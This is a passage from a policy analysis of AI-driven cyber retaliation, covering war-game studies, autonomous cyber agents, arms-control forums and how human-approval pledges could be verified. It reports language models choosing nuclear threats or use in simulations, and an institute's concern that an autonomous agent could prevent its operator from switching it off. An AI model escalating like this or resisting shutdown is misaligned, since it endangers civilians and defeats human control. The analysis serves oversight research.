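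The effect of deadlines may be the most worrying result for automatic defence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, software that has to respond to an attack within seconds always has a deadline, and testing it without one could make it look safer than it is.

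Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions but many more of them. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. Most of these choices were threats. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions.

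That inconsistency undermines the argument for automating retaliation as a form of commitment. Schelling's driver is convincing because the car will certainly go straight on. If a model produces a threat of war on one run and no action on the next, an adversary cannot be sure what it will do. A simple program with a fixed trigger would be consistent, but it would also be easier to provoke and evade.

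In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) give a reason to think that AI escalation doesn't come from the models alone. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. They made only a few runs and say that these can't establish the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the aims and how players choose their moves.

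If they are right, the instruction matters as much as the model. The same software could behave very differently if told to "make them regret it" rather than "stop the attack". None of these games tested defensive software on a real network, though, so their nuclear percentages don't predict how often such software would retaliate.

### When two automatic systems meet

A system that behaves sensibly alone can still cause trouble when it interacts with another. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as fast.

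According to the US regulators' joint report, a fund company had started a program to sell futures contracts (bets on the level of the market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Each program was following its instructions, but the reselling raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Researchers have since disputed how much this seller mattered, and a trader in London eventually pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel, a deception similar to the provocateur's forged attack.

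Automatic retaliation could produce the same kind of loop. Some analysts call this a "flash war", a term also used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. If two countries' systems each answer an attack with a fixed multiple r of the damage they detect, a reply and counter-reply together multiply the damage by r².

| Each side's reply to damage of 1 | Damage after one exchange | After ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
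| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |

Retaliation that matches the damage received is the borderline between a conflict that shrinks and one that grows, and a small error is enough to cross it. Suppose both governments set their systems to answer with 90 percent of the damage they receive, but both systems overestimate that damage by a quarter. Each reply then does 1.125 times the damage of the attack before it. If each side replies once a second, the damage per attack grows more than tenfold in ten seconds, although both governments chose a setting that should have made it shrink.

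Real attacks wouldn't grow so smoothly, because each side would run out of prepared targets. That limit weakens as AI agents get better at finding new targets.

The stock market also had safeguards. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades. No third party can do this for two hostile states. Neither can pause the other's software, and nobody can undo the harm caused when a hospital's systems go down for an hour. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that if combat moved too fast for people to keep up, they might lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

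### Highly autonomous agents and nuclear command

The Just Security article on AI-run operations summarises a 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute uses the name "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could carry out, from start to finish, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. It thinks such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy suggest this estimate is, if anything, cautious.

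The institute worries that these agents could cause escalation that nobody intends, for two reasons. Cheaper operations mean more of them against military systems, and so more chances to hit the wrong target. People also know less about how an autonomous agent can fail than about how ordinary malware can. The institute doesn't expect the agents to make governments choose war more often, because governments would still know how much harm a war would do and could still talk to each other during a crisis.

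The most important factor is how much time the victim has to find out what happened. An attack on banks or hospitals may do great harm but leaves days for diplomacy. A state that deliberately wrecks another's ports or power grid has probably already prepared for war. The dangerous case is an intrusion into a conventional military network that also serves nuclear forces, as some satellites and communication links do. During a crisis, the victim could take it for an attempt to blind its nuclear forces before a first strike. A Russian missile would need only about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to find out what the intrusion was for.

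American commanders consider the present cyber threat to their nuclear command systems fairly minimal, partly because the old equipment has few connections to other systems. The risk is therefore probably low today, though modernisation will add connections. Automatic retaliation would still be an especially bad way to take that risk, because the software would follow an intruder into whatever network the intrusion seemed to come from.

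The institute also fears that an operator could lose control of an agent through a design fault, sabotage or unexpected interactions with other agents. An agent built to evade defenders and keep working under attack would have many of the abilities needed to stop its operator from switching it off.

Its recommendations fall under three aims:

- **Understand the threat.** Governments should test what such agents can do in realistic attacks, follow who is acquiring them and set up a standard way to report agents that behave strangely.
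- **Defend against it.** They should pay for tools that poorly funded utilities, hospitals and volunteer software projects can actually use, and make it harder for attackers to obtain computing power and money.
- **Restrain their own use.** They should build in monitoring and emergency stops, promise not to use the agents against nuclear command systems, and affirm that existing norms protecting civilians and critical infrastructure apply to them.

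The institute doesn't propose a ban, because it thinks states want these agents too much to accept one. Its promise about nuclear command is a sensible minimum, but an agent that can't tell that a satellite link also carries nuclear orders could break the promise by mistake. Requiring a person to approve each new target would give someone who might know this a chance to stop the agent. The institute asks for senior approval of high-risk operations only, which would leave open whether software may start the rest on its own.

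### Automatic replies that punish nobody

People who want machine-speed defence can answer that most of these dangers come from retaliation rather than automation. A narrow, easily reversed response avoids nearly all of them. Software can block an attacking address at its own gateway without identifying who is behind the attack. A forged address may cause it to cut off an innocent visitor for a while, but can't make it attack a hospital abroad. Blocking also does no damage in return, so r in the table is zero and the loop never starts.

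The model leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that automatic blocking stops one of the four attacks each year, preventing a loss of 100, and that a wrong block causes a loss of 1 instead of 300. The software could then make almost two mistakes a week and still be worthwhile.

Blocking can also deter attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish threats to punish an attacker from threats to make the attack fail. Schelling's commitment suits the second kind well. A government can announce that its software always blocks attacks, and attackers who believe it have less reason to try. The government need not reveal the exact trigger, and a provocateur gains little by setting it off.

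The argument gets weaker once the response leaves the defender's network. If the software interrupts a foreign relay for an hour, the connection can be restored, but a clinic that depends on the same machine will still have lost an hour of service. The relay's government may also have software that treats the interruption as an attack. Standing approval for such an interruption should therefore let the software act only once per incident, and require it to end the interruption automatically and refer any reply from the other side to a person. With those limits, two systems could still briefly disrupt each other, but neither could start a long exchange.

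An attacker who is only ever blocked has nothing to lose and will try again. That is a good reason to punish attackers, but not to do so within seconds. A government could, for example, promise to publish its findings on every serious attack within 90 days and to say what it will do in response. Attackers would be less certain of retaliation than if it were automatic, but nobody could trigger it just by forging a source address.

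## Choosing where to agree the rule: autonomous weapons talks and UN cyber talks

A government can adopt the approval rule alone, but other governments' software could still enter its citizens' computers, so it has a reason to want an international agreement. Diplomats have spent over a decade in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, and even longer at the United Nations discussing what states may do to one another's computers. Neither set of talks squarely covers an AI agent that breaks into a foreign server by itself, because the weapons talks concentrate on machines that kill and the cyber talks on hacking by people. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, the best-known national policy on the subject, left the same gap.

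### The Pentagon's cyber exclusion

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps this standard. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Once the forces have the weapon, a commander can let it select its own targets within the intended time and area.

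The 2012 text excludes autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 text excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, lists the January 2023 version as the latest.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters why the directive excludes cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said several other policies already governed them, and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to this one. One such policy, NSPM-13, deals with who may approve an operation, but it is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits which machines software may choose. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, and that the United States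 has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The other policies may explain why the Pentagon left cyber operations out of the directive, but they don't show that any other document covers software's choice of targets.

Horowitz did not mention the other obvious reasons for treating cyber operations differently, which are their effects, speed and secrecy. Hacking seldom kills anyone, but the directive already applies to non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming a radar, and gives some of it a lighter procedure. It could have done the same for disabling a server.

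Speed is a better reason, but the directive already allows for it. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire only at objects and an operator supervises them. A missile defence system may therefore react faster than its crew can deliberate. Like the approval rule, the exemption gives machines the most freedom when they defend the operator's own side. A cyber version could limit the exemption to actions inside the military's own network.

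States have good reason to keep a cyber tool secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the rule about who approves its use. The Pentagon, for example, publishes Directive 3000.09 without publishing the details of each weapon.

Deleting the exclusion would not create the approval rule. A program that disables servers might be exempt as non-lethal force against equipment, and approving the program once could count as "appropriate" judgement. The Pentagon would need a separate directive on cyber operations specifying when a person must approve the target.

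Companies' limits on their models don't fill the gap either. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Neither limit concerned hacking abroad.

### What counts as a weapon in Geneva

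The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ..." that can, without intervention by a person operating it, identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death.

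A program that locks criminals out of a rented server is clearly outside this definition, because nobody dies. An agent that chooses targets for a missile battery can fall within it as one of the components. An agent that could switch off ventilators in a hospital is harder to classify. It can kill, but the definition also requires a weapon, and states have not settled whether software can be one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December, neither defines "weapon" nor mentions cyber operations.

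The chair's explanation makes this harder. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. A general-purpose hacking agent that defends a ministry may well be able to switch off a ventilator. If software can be a weapon, the definition might cover a large share of advanced defensive agents. If it can't, the definition leaves out even an agent built to kill patients. Governments are unlikely to want either result, which is a good reason to deal with cyber operations in a separate text.

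EJIL: Talk! describes a similar problem with networks of sensors and weapons. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought "operating together" meant much the same. According to EJIL: Talk!, this is doubtful because the looser wording could include any sensor or program that might contribute to an attack.

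The elements are also limited to war. They call for human judgement and control to ensure that states comply with the law of armed conflict. The ransomware server in the hospital case was not part of an armed conflict, so this requirement would not have applied even if the intruding software had counted as a weapon.

Governments have said much about human control in these talks, but little or nothing about software on its own. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records that Russia wanted to leave the forms of control to each state and saw no need for new restrictions. Austria regretted that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute,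 and asked for negotiations on a binding protocol. Britain and China welcomed the report. None of these five statements mentions cyber operations.

Even so, a drafter of the approval rule can borrow from the Geneva talks. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets, picked out by the people planning an attack, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Choosing within a class counts as autonomy. An order against a ransomware gang needs the same distinction, because twelve servers that an officer has seen in a file are a specific group, while "the gang's servers" is a class. The December draft also proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would stop a system from significantly changing its own mission. All of these would make sense in an approval for a cyber operation.

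The draft definition also has a gap that it would be unwise to copy into a cyber rule. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the definition would not cover AI systems that only advise people on targets. Under a cyber rule with the same gap, an agent that writes the approval file for a tired officer would not count as autonomous, even if the officer signs whatever it writes.

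On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to work towards an international agreement. A majority wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that states left open whether it will bind them. The definition may also change, because the December draft allowed certain types of system to be excluded later. Negotiators could still add an exclusion like the Pentagon's.

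### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

The UN cyber talks cover peacetime hacking that kills nobody, which the weapons talks leave out. Their main product is eleven voluntary norms from 2015, including those on assistance and on CERTs. Under another of these norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. A state whose software enters a foreign server one second after an alarm can hardly have done that, so this norm is a natural place to attach the approval rule.

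The talks have produced little since. Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* calls the 2015 agreement the high point and finds little new in the final report of the open-ended working group, the forum for all UN members that ended in July 2025. A permanent mechanism has replaced the group. Global Partners Digital's *Consensus at what cost?* (2025) treats the agreement on that mechanism as a major achievement but raises serious concerns about what states gave up to get it.

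In the final report, states recognised AI as a security risk alongside ransomware, cybercrime and quantum technology but agreed on no concrete measures, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. They also dropped proposals to oversee commercial spyware. That is a bad sign for the approval rule, which would also limit tools that governments use in secret.

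A drafter could try to avoid a dispute over new norms by presenting the rule as advice on applying an existing one, but this has difficulties too. Digital Watch reports that the working group removed even a voluntary checklist for putting the existing norms into practice from the main report, and that many delegations were disappointed.

The norms also fit autonomous agents badly because they were written for state actions carried out by people. Csernatoni and Pawlak make a similar criticism of European Union law. They think it has enough rules, but that these were written for human operators and static software. They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people stood behind 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety each. Suppose a cyber command worked at that ratio and each agent requested approval to enter one foreign machine an hour.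 Every agent would have a human operator, but the operators would have only about 40 seconds for each request, which is too little time to judge it. A useful norm must therefore require a person to decide whether the agent may enter the machine, as well as to be in charge of the agent.

### Two smaller agreements

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to more cyber operations than Directive 3000.09 does. Its members say they will keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A state could keep all these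 commitments while using an agent that chose and entered foreign servers under a general order. The declaration is still a convenient starting point, because its members could add a sentence on cyber operations without first agreeing what a weapon is.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is mainly about the safety of AI models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the United States and China did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help a victim recognise a stray test model, like OpenAI's at Hugging Face. But the call sets no common limits on risk, and sharing alerts doesn't settle who may approve a response.

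### Comparing four homes for the rule

| Forum | Who would take part | What helps | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaty | The main military powers, including the United States, Russia and China | Existing language on human control and groups of targets | The text is about weapons, deaths and armed conflict; one state can block consensus |
| UN cyber norm | All UN members | It would cover peacetime hacking and extend norms that states already accept | It would be voluntary; one state can block consensus here too |
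| Agreement among a few states | Governments with similar laws | They can settle details and exchange secret information | China and Russia would probably stay out |
| National policy | One government | It can be quick, precise and binding on officials and contractors | A later government can withdraw it, and foreigners have no say |

National policy is the best place to start. Many arms limits gain a state nothing unless its rivals adopt them too, but most of this rule's benefit comes from sparing bystanders and avoiding strikes on the wrong country, which a state achieves whatever others do. The rule also interrupts an exchange between two automatic systems even if only one side follows it, because the exchange can't continue at machine speed once one side waits for human approval.

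An agreement among a few states could come next, since Japan's act and the American programme for private companies already leave the decision to enter a foreign computer to a person. Neither specifies how many machines software may choose under one approval, so an agreement could add that rule. Its members would mostly be allies, which would make it less useful in a crisis with a rival, though still of some use. Cyber Command has also acted on servers in friendly countries, and the host governments would have an interest in knowing that a person had chosen those servers.

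The UN is worth trying in parallel, mainly because the dentist's government is unlikely to belong to any small group. The weapons treaty should come last, because adding cyber operations to it would give the states that oppose any treaty another reason to delay and would require rewriting the definition.

### One sentence of norm text

A drafter could offer all four forums the same sentence:

> A state responding to malicious cyber activity should not let software alter a computer, take control of it or extract private data from it without the permission of those entitled to control it, unless a responsible official has first approved that action against that computer or a specific group of computers.

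In Geneva, delegates would ask why a weapons treaty should protect a computer. Those who accepted the idea would then argue over the phrase "first approved". Türkiye could object that people may authorise a mission in advance without supervising every step, and Russia could object that each state should choose its own form of control. "Specific group" might cause less disagreement, because the chair has already recorded an interpretation of a similar phrase.

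At the UN, "unless" would be the riskiest word in the rule, because governments that regard any unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty, as France and the African Union do, could read it as permission to break in once an official has signed. The drafter would have to add that approval doesn't make an unlawful act lawful. Intelligence agencies would dislike "extract private data", because investigators often enter a relay to find out who is behind it. The drafter could accept losing those words, since software would still need approval to alter a machine or take control of it, and most intrusions involve one or the other.

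Close allies would probably accept the principle but disagree about how large a group of servers one approval could cover. An American commander would want the approval to include servers that a gang rents the following week, whereas a country that hosts many data centres would want each server listed. They could compromise by allowing a few narrowly described replacement servers.

Within a single government, the dispute would be over who counts as a "responsible official". The armed forces would propose a duty officer, the foreign ministry would want someone more senior, and the intelligence agency would ask for an exemption. The sentence should also exclude contractors' employees, as the American programme does by allowing only its two directors to give approval.

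## Making a pledge of human approval checkable

A state that made this pledge could break it without anyone abroad noticing. If the state enters a server and changes the criminals' login details, the server's logs look the same whether a minister spent 40 minutes on the decision or an AI agent made it alone.

The human approval rule protects bystanders even if no other government believes the state follows it. But if rivals don't believe it and expect the state's software to strike quickly, they may set their own to do the same.

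### Requirement, approval and judgement

A state might try to prove that its rules require approval, that an official approved a particular operation, or that the official exercised real judgement. Each claim needs different evidence. A published law shows that approval is required, but an agency can ignore it. A signed and dated file is evidence that an official approved one operation, though the official may not have read it. Evidence of judgement has to come from many requests, and consists of how long officials spend on them, how often they refuse, and whether they catch faults deliberately placed in practice requests.

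*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that, besides having a person somewhere in the chain, a system should let officers reject the software's advice without disrupting the work and see which model, data and rules produced it. The system should automatically refer doubtful or grave cases to someone more senior, and the software's output should never directly trigger a consequential action. An inspector could check all these features in a demonstration, but would not learn whether officers ever reject the advice.

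Inspecting the software for a hidden autonomous mode is much less promising. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and they call it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such option exists. The same is true of a hacking agent, because its operator can tell it to wait for approval during an inspection and to act without approval the next day.

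### Sealed records for weapons

Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore proposed checking each use of a weapon afterwards. The weapon's control console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Both people would carry their codes in physical keys, and the weapon would not work without the keys.

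The state would keep this record, but a device on the console would compute the record's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Anyone with the file can compute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, and changing a single comma produces a different hash. The device, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design would be public, would store the hash with the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits.

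A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and receive the console's hash over the weapon's own communications link. If the command came before the shot and the weapon holds the matching hash, the weapon was at least in contact with that console. If somebody alleged that the weapon acted alone, the organisation would ask for the record and check it against the hash.

Gubrud and Altmann call this a sketch and acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Like the Pentagon's directive, their treaty would exempt supervised defences against incoming missiles when people are in danger and have no time to react.

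### The same idea for a foreign server

Few states would let foreign inspectors into a cyber command, so in a version for cyber operations the state would publish the hashes itself. In the hypothetical hospital case, it would work as follows:

1. At 21:40 the minister approves the lockout with a personal key. The record contains the approval file, the minister's questions and the time at which the minister opened the file.
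2. Software adds a long random number to the record and computes the hash. Without that number, a rival who knew the standard form could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash. A random number of 256 bits has about 10^77 possible values, so guessing becomes hopeless.
3. At 21:45 the state publishes the hash in several places that it can't alter later, such as a UN register and foreign newspapers.
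4. At 22:00 the software enters the server. The agency's outgoing gateway takes the place of the glass box on the weapon. It lets the commands through only if a published approval covers that server, and it logs the time.
5. Weeks later the neutral country complains. The state gives the record and the random number to an inquiry that both governments have agreed on, and the inquiry recomputes the hash.

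A hash that appeared only before operations would warn the criminals, so the state should publish one string every 15 minutes, whether or not it has approved anything. A Merkle tree, a standard technique, combines many hashes into one such string by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To let others check one approval out of 1,024, the state reveals that record and ten hashes, which disclose nothing about the remaining approvals.

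A match proves that the file existed by 21:45 and that nobody has changed it since. If the file also quotes a log entry that one of the hospitals recorded at 20:35, the file must have been completed between 20:35 and 21:45. The inquiry then knows that the approval came after the attack and before the response.

### How a state could cheat

The most serious weakness is that a state can carry out an operation without recording it. The treaty organisation in Gubrud and Altmann's plan would register every remotely operated weapon, but an AI agent can run on any rented computer and bypass the official gateway. The neutral country can point out that the intrusion it found has no recorded approval, and the state can reply that somebody else was responsible. Sealed records therefore work best when it is already clear who was responsible, or when a state wants to rebut a false accusation.

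A state could also seal approvals for every server it might want to enter, let software choose among them, and later open only the one it needs. Requiring each file to cite evidence from the current attack makes this harder. Letting a domestic overseer see all the sealed approvals also helps, because the overseer would notice 900 approvals in one night. Bulk signing would be noticeable in the same way. If a single approval covers 5,000 machines, the opened record shows that, but only after the operation.

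Software might also hold the minister's signing key. Gharib and Burns (2026) note in *A-Tag* that a digital signature doesn't show that a live human was present. They propose a tag that links a file, at the moment of signing, to tiny movements characteristic of human muscle control. Both work for Aerendir Mobile, which has a commercial interest in the technology. The tag would show that a living person triggered the approval, but Gharib and Burns don't claim that it identifies the person. Nor would it show that the person had reviewed the file, since an officer could click through 900 files without reading them and still tag each one.

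Opening a record can expose secrets, such as the vulnerability that the specialists used. The state can limit this by hashing each part of the file separately, then revealing the target, the time and the approver's rank while keeping the method sealed. It still can't hide that it broke into the server. Many governments would rather leave an accusation unanswered than admit that, and their reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than any technical one.

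### Timing the reply

Outsiders can run one test of the pledge without the state's help, by timing its replies to attacks. If a reply hits the attacker's machine three seconds after an attack begins, nobody had time to read a file about that attack and approve that reply. An official may still have given standing approval, or the reply may be an unrelated operation that happened to start at that moment, though a run of such replies makes coincidence implausible. A state that relies on standing approvals should therefore seal those as well, so that it can later show what an official had permitted.

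A slow reply doesn't prove that a person approved it, because a programmer can make software wait 40 minutes. But a state that fakes approval with a delay gives up the speed that makes automatic retaliation dangerous. With a 40-minute wait before each strike, ten strikes take nearly seven hours, which gives people on both sides time to intervene.

The attacker is usually best placed to measure the delay between an attack and the response, but is also the party other governments are least likely to believe. A rival could time the response by staging a small attack from its own machine, but that would mean committing an intrusion, and a system that did not strike back once might still do so the next time.

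### A score for human control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (October 2026) try to measure human control with a single number, the weighted average of a system's scores from 0 to 1 on five questions. They also score a hypothetical defensive AI, designed to be about the least strictly governed system that would pass.

| Question | Weight | Hypothetical system |
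|---|---|---|
| Does the state understand how the system behaves? | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Can the state list its targets in advance? | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Can somebody stop it at any moment? | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| How long do people have before an action becomes irreversible? | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Can an outside body review a log of every action? | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.91** |

The pass mark depends on the targets:

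pass mark = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. The eleven real operations assessed all scored between 0.19 and 0.66, including Stuxnet at 0.44 and Olympic Destroyer at 0.27.

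The hypothetical system is not allowed to disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks. It also has a public legal review, a real-time off switch, and logs that legislators review within 30 days. It passes at a π of 0.85, but not against wholly civilian targets. Nayak and colleagues then had three separate sessions of one language model apply the same scoring guide independently. All three gave the system between 0.80 and 0.82, below even the lower pass mark, though their close agreement may reflect a shared bias. The pass was fragile anyway, because lowering every score by 0.035 would make the system fail. Nayak and colleagues call the pass their weakest claim and describe the weights as illustrative.

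Even a reliable score would not show whether a state follows the approval rule. The scale gives points for human supervision on the loop, meaning the ability to stop a system, and a system can get full marks on that question even if it never needs permission to act. The hypothetical system's restrictions are also looser than the rule because they don't forbid breaking in, staying in or copying data abroad, actions that Nayak and colleagues list separately from disrupting and destroying.

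Their survey of existing tools is more encouraging. In every publicly disclosed government defensive AI tool they found, including threat-hunting tools at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an analyst still decides on each action. If that is right, the approval rule would require little change from governments at present. But the survey can't cover secret tools, and one of its examples, the NSA's Turbine, is doubtful. Leaked documents published by The Intercept in 2014 describe Turbine as a system for controlling spyware on other people's computers automatically and in groups.

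### Pledges between Washington and Beijing

States sometimes promise human control without offering proof. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary echoed the statement, according to the newspaper Dawn. The one-sentence statement doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it.

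The nuclear pledge is still fairly believable, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. The temptation to cheat is much stronger in cyber operations, which are frequent and deniable, and an agency can carry out more of them if it lets software choose the targets. A similar pledge about cyber operations would therefore be less believable without supporting evidence.

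Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of forbidding autonomy in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a cyber command that disables a foreign server, but the second probably would not. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

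The two countries had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). A hotline becomes more useful if the pledge is credible, even though it can't prove that anyone approved an operation, because a government that believes its rival always requires human approval will assume every intrusion is deliberate. If an agent strays into a military network by mistake, its operator needs a quick way to say so, and offering to open the sealed records would make the explanation more convincing.

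### Checks at home

A domestic overseer can see far more than a foreign government can. Japan's oversight commission, for example, receives the requests themselves. An overseer could also compare approvals with operations, using response logs like those the *SecODD* framework relies on. Suppose an agency carries out 8,000 operations a year and 5 percent of them lack approval. An inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved operation. If only eight of the 8,000 lack approval, the chance falls to about 6 percent, so the inspector should examine the most dangerous operations individually. The inspector also has to draw the sample from the gateway's traffic logs, because unapproved operations won't appear in a list of approvals.

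Nayak and colleagues propose two checks before a system enters service. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful, but no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They want a panel that includes an independent AI expert to carry out these reviews and deposit its findings with the Red Cross. They also want parliament, rather than the government alone, to authorise autonomous systems that may act against civilian targets. A state can adopt both measures by itself.

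Foreigners still have to trust the overseer. It helps a little to publish the number of requests and refusals, the median time an officer spent on each request, and the share of faulty practice requests that officers caught. A government could invent these figures, but it would need the overseer's staff to go along with it.

Publishing the rule as doctrine is easier still. Soldiers can then cite it when they refuse an order, and journalists and courts can use it to judge what counts as a breach, though publication doesn't show that anyone follows the rule.

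### Research on verifying AI agreements

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that AI lacks a comparable physical feature to measure. They think it may be too early for agreed limits on military AI, and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

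Most of the newer technical work concerns the training and mass use of very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches designed for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months: security features in AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A single cyber operation, such as an AI agent's takeover of the Zero Energy test network, would fall within the sensors' margin of error. It also involves too few people for whistleblowers and interviews to be dependable. Chip features and network taps might eventually cover such small uses, but much of that technology doesn't exist yet.

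A drone is easier to check with special chips than a hacking agent is, because the drone carries its chips with it, while the agent can move to a computer without them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to one another that their drones require a human in the loop. Its companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists checking the configuration of military systems among the more speculative uses of such hardware.

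*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can re-run a model's computation and get exactly the same output. After an incident, an inquiry could therefore replay an agent's recorded inputs to see whether it stopped to ask for approval. The state would have to give the inquiry access to the model and to have kept honest records of those inputs.

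Simpler methods may achieve more. Scher (2026) compares 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. Keeping records and disclosing them on request is easier than admitting resident auditors, but gives weaker evidence. Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions take little effort to collect, but don't help against a highly competent cheat.

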